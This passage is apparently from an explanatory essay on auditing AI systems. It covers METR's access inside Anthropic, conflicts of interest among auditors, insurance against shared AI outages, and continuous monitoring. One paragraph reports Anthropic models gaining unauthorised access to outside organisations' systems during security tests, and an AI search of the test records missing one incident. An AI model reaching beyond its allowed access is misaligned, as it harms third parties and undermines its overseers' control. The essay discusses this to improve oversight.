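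In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator it had chosen itself, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people can find serious problems in the areas they reach, but they can't give assurance about the rest.

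A deeper audit of a provider also can't show that its customers are resilient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI, but a bank would still need to run its own drill for losing its provider.

### The market for auditors

Most audits are sold in a private market, where the organisation under review pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and that a public-interest body audit the auditors. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company, so they may gain if the market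 for audits grows.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance plans a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors before any scheme to certify them. This should make incompetent audits less common, but a skilled auditor still can't examine records that the client withholds. Building a profession also takes years, and the systems it examines change within months. New York's experience suggests that someone would have to check the auditors' work, since the city's department missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found.

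Insurance could give someone other than the client a reason to check whether a firm's fallback works. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of an AI outage that would cost it £2 million, an expected loss of £100,000 a year. If a tested fallback cuts the cost of an outage to £400,000, the expected loss falls to £20,000. An insurer could take up to £80,000 off the premium for firms that pass a drill, but it would lose money if it accepted bad drills as evidence that the fallback works.

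Insurers find this harder when many customers depend on one provider. If 1,000 such firms, none with a fallback, fail independently, about 50 claim each year and the insurer pays out roughly £100 million. If they all use the same model and only its failure causes their losses, nobody claims in 19 years out of 20, and in the other year they claim £2 billion together. The average yearly payout is the same, but an insurer that held only enough money for an average year would be ruined. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have already asked to exclude some AI risks, and they want governments to settle these requests quickly. Insurance covers the policyholder's losses, so an insurer also has little reason to check for harm to people who can't claim against the firm.

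### Monitoring between audits

An agent that approves 1,000 refunds a day will approve 365,000 between one annual audit and the next. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that audits of documents can't keep up with such systems. They propose linking each claim about an AI system to the controls that support it and to data that software collects while the system runs. The software marks each control as passed or failed and combines the results across the organisation. Cybersecurity teams already monitor their defences in a similar way.

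Lupo and colleagues demonstrated the method by applying Australian government guidance to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They also scored their framework as ready for continuous use, but on a benchmark they designed themselves. No independent result yet shows that the framework would catch failures earlier than existing methods.

Continuous monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An AI agent searched about 141,000 records of the tests and helped identify three incidents, but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic's staff found those records only while assembling material to share with METR. They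 then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

The episode supports using both methods. No outside team could have read 481 million records, but the need to prepare for an outside team's review exposed a gap in the automated search. An auditor who relies on monitoring therefore needs to test the monitor, for example by planting a known failure and checking whether the software reports it.

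Monitoring works best for events that leave a digital record. It can time every response from the hospital's triage software but can't show how well nurses would rank patients without the software. A firm that replaced its drills with monitoring would have less evidence about whether its fallback works, even though it would have more data about the AI.

### The best evidence for each claim

The table gives a testable claim for each of the five dimensions and for emergency use, with the evidence that would best support it.

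| | Claim to support | Best available evidence | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | The service stays within its impact tolerance if its main model provider fails | An unannounced drill that moves a full day's real work to the fallback, with a register of shared suppliers | Whether a second supplier could cope if every customer switched to it at once |
| Environmental | The data centre keeps running through a heatwave or a grid fault | A test under full load with some equipment deliberately out of service | Combinations of faults that nobody tried, and the strain on the neighbours' power and water |
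| Cyber | An attacker who controls the AI can't steal more than a set amount | A test in which assessors control the model themselves and try to do as much damage as they can | Routes that open when someone connects the AI to another system, and harm from false answers that users believe |
| Social | Staff can still do the work to a set standard without AI | Regular measurements of unaided work while staff still use AI on other days | Whether the skill will last, and how well people outside the organisation would cope |
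| Regulatory | The organisation can show that it is complying within days of a rule change | A timed drill with an invented rule | Whether compliance makes anyone safer, and whether the real rule will survive |
| Emergency use | The tool does more good than the existing method during this emergency | A comparison of both on cases from places that didn't supply the training data, followed by independent live monitoring | Performance after conditions change, and harm that nobody can reverse |
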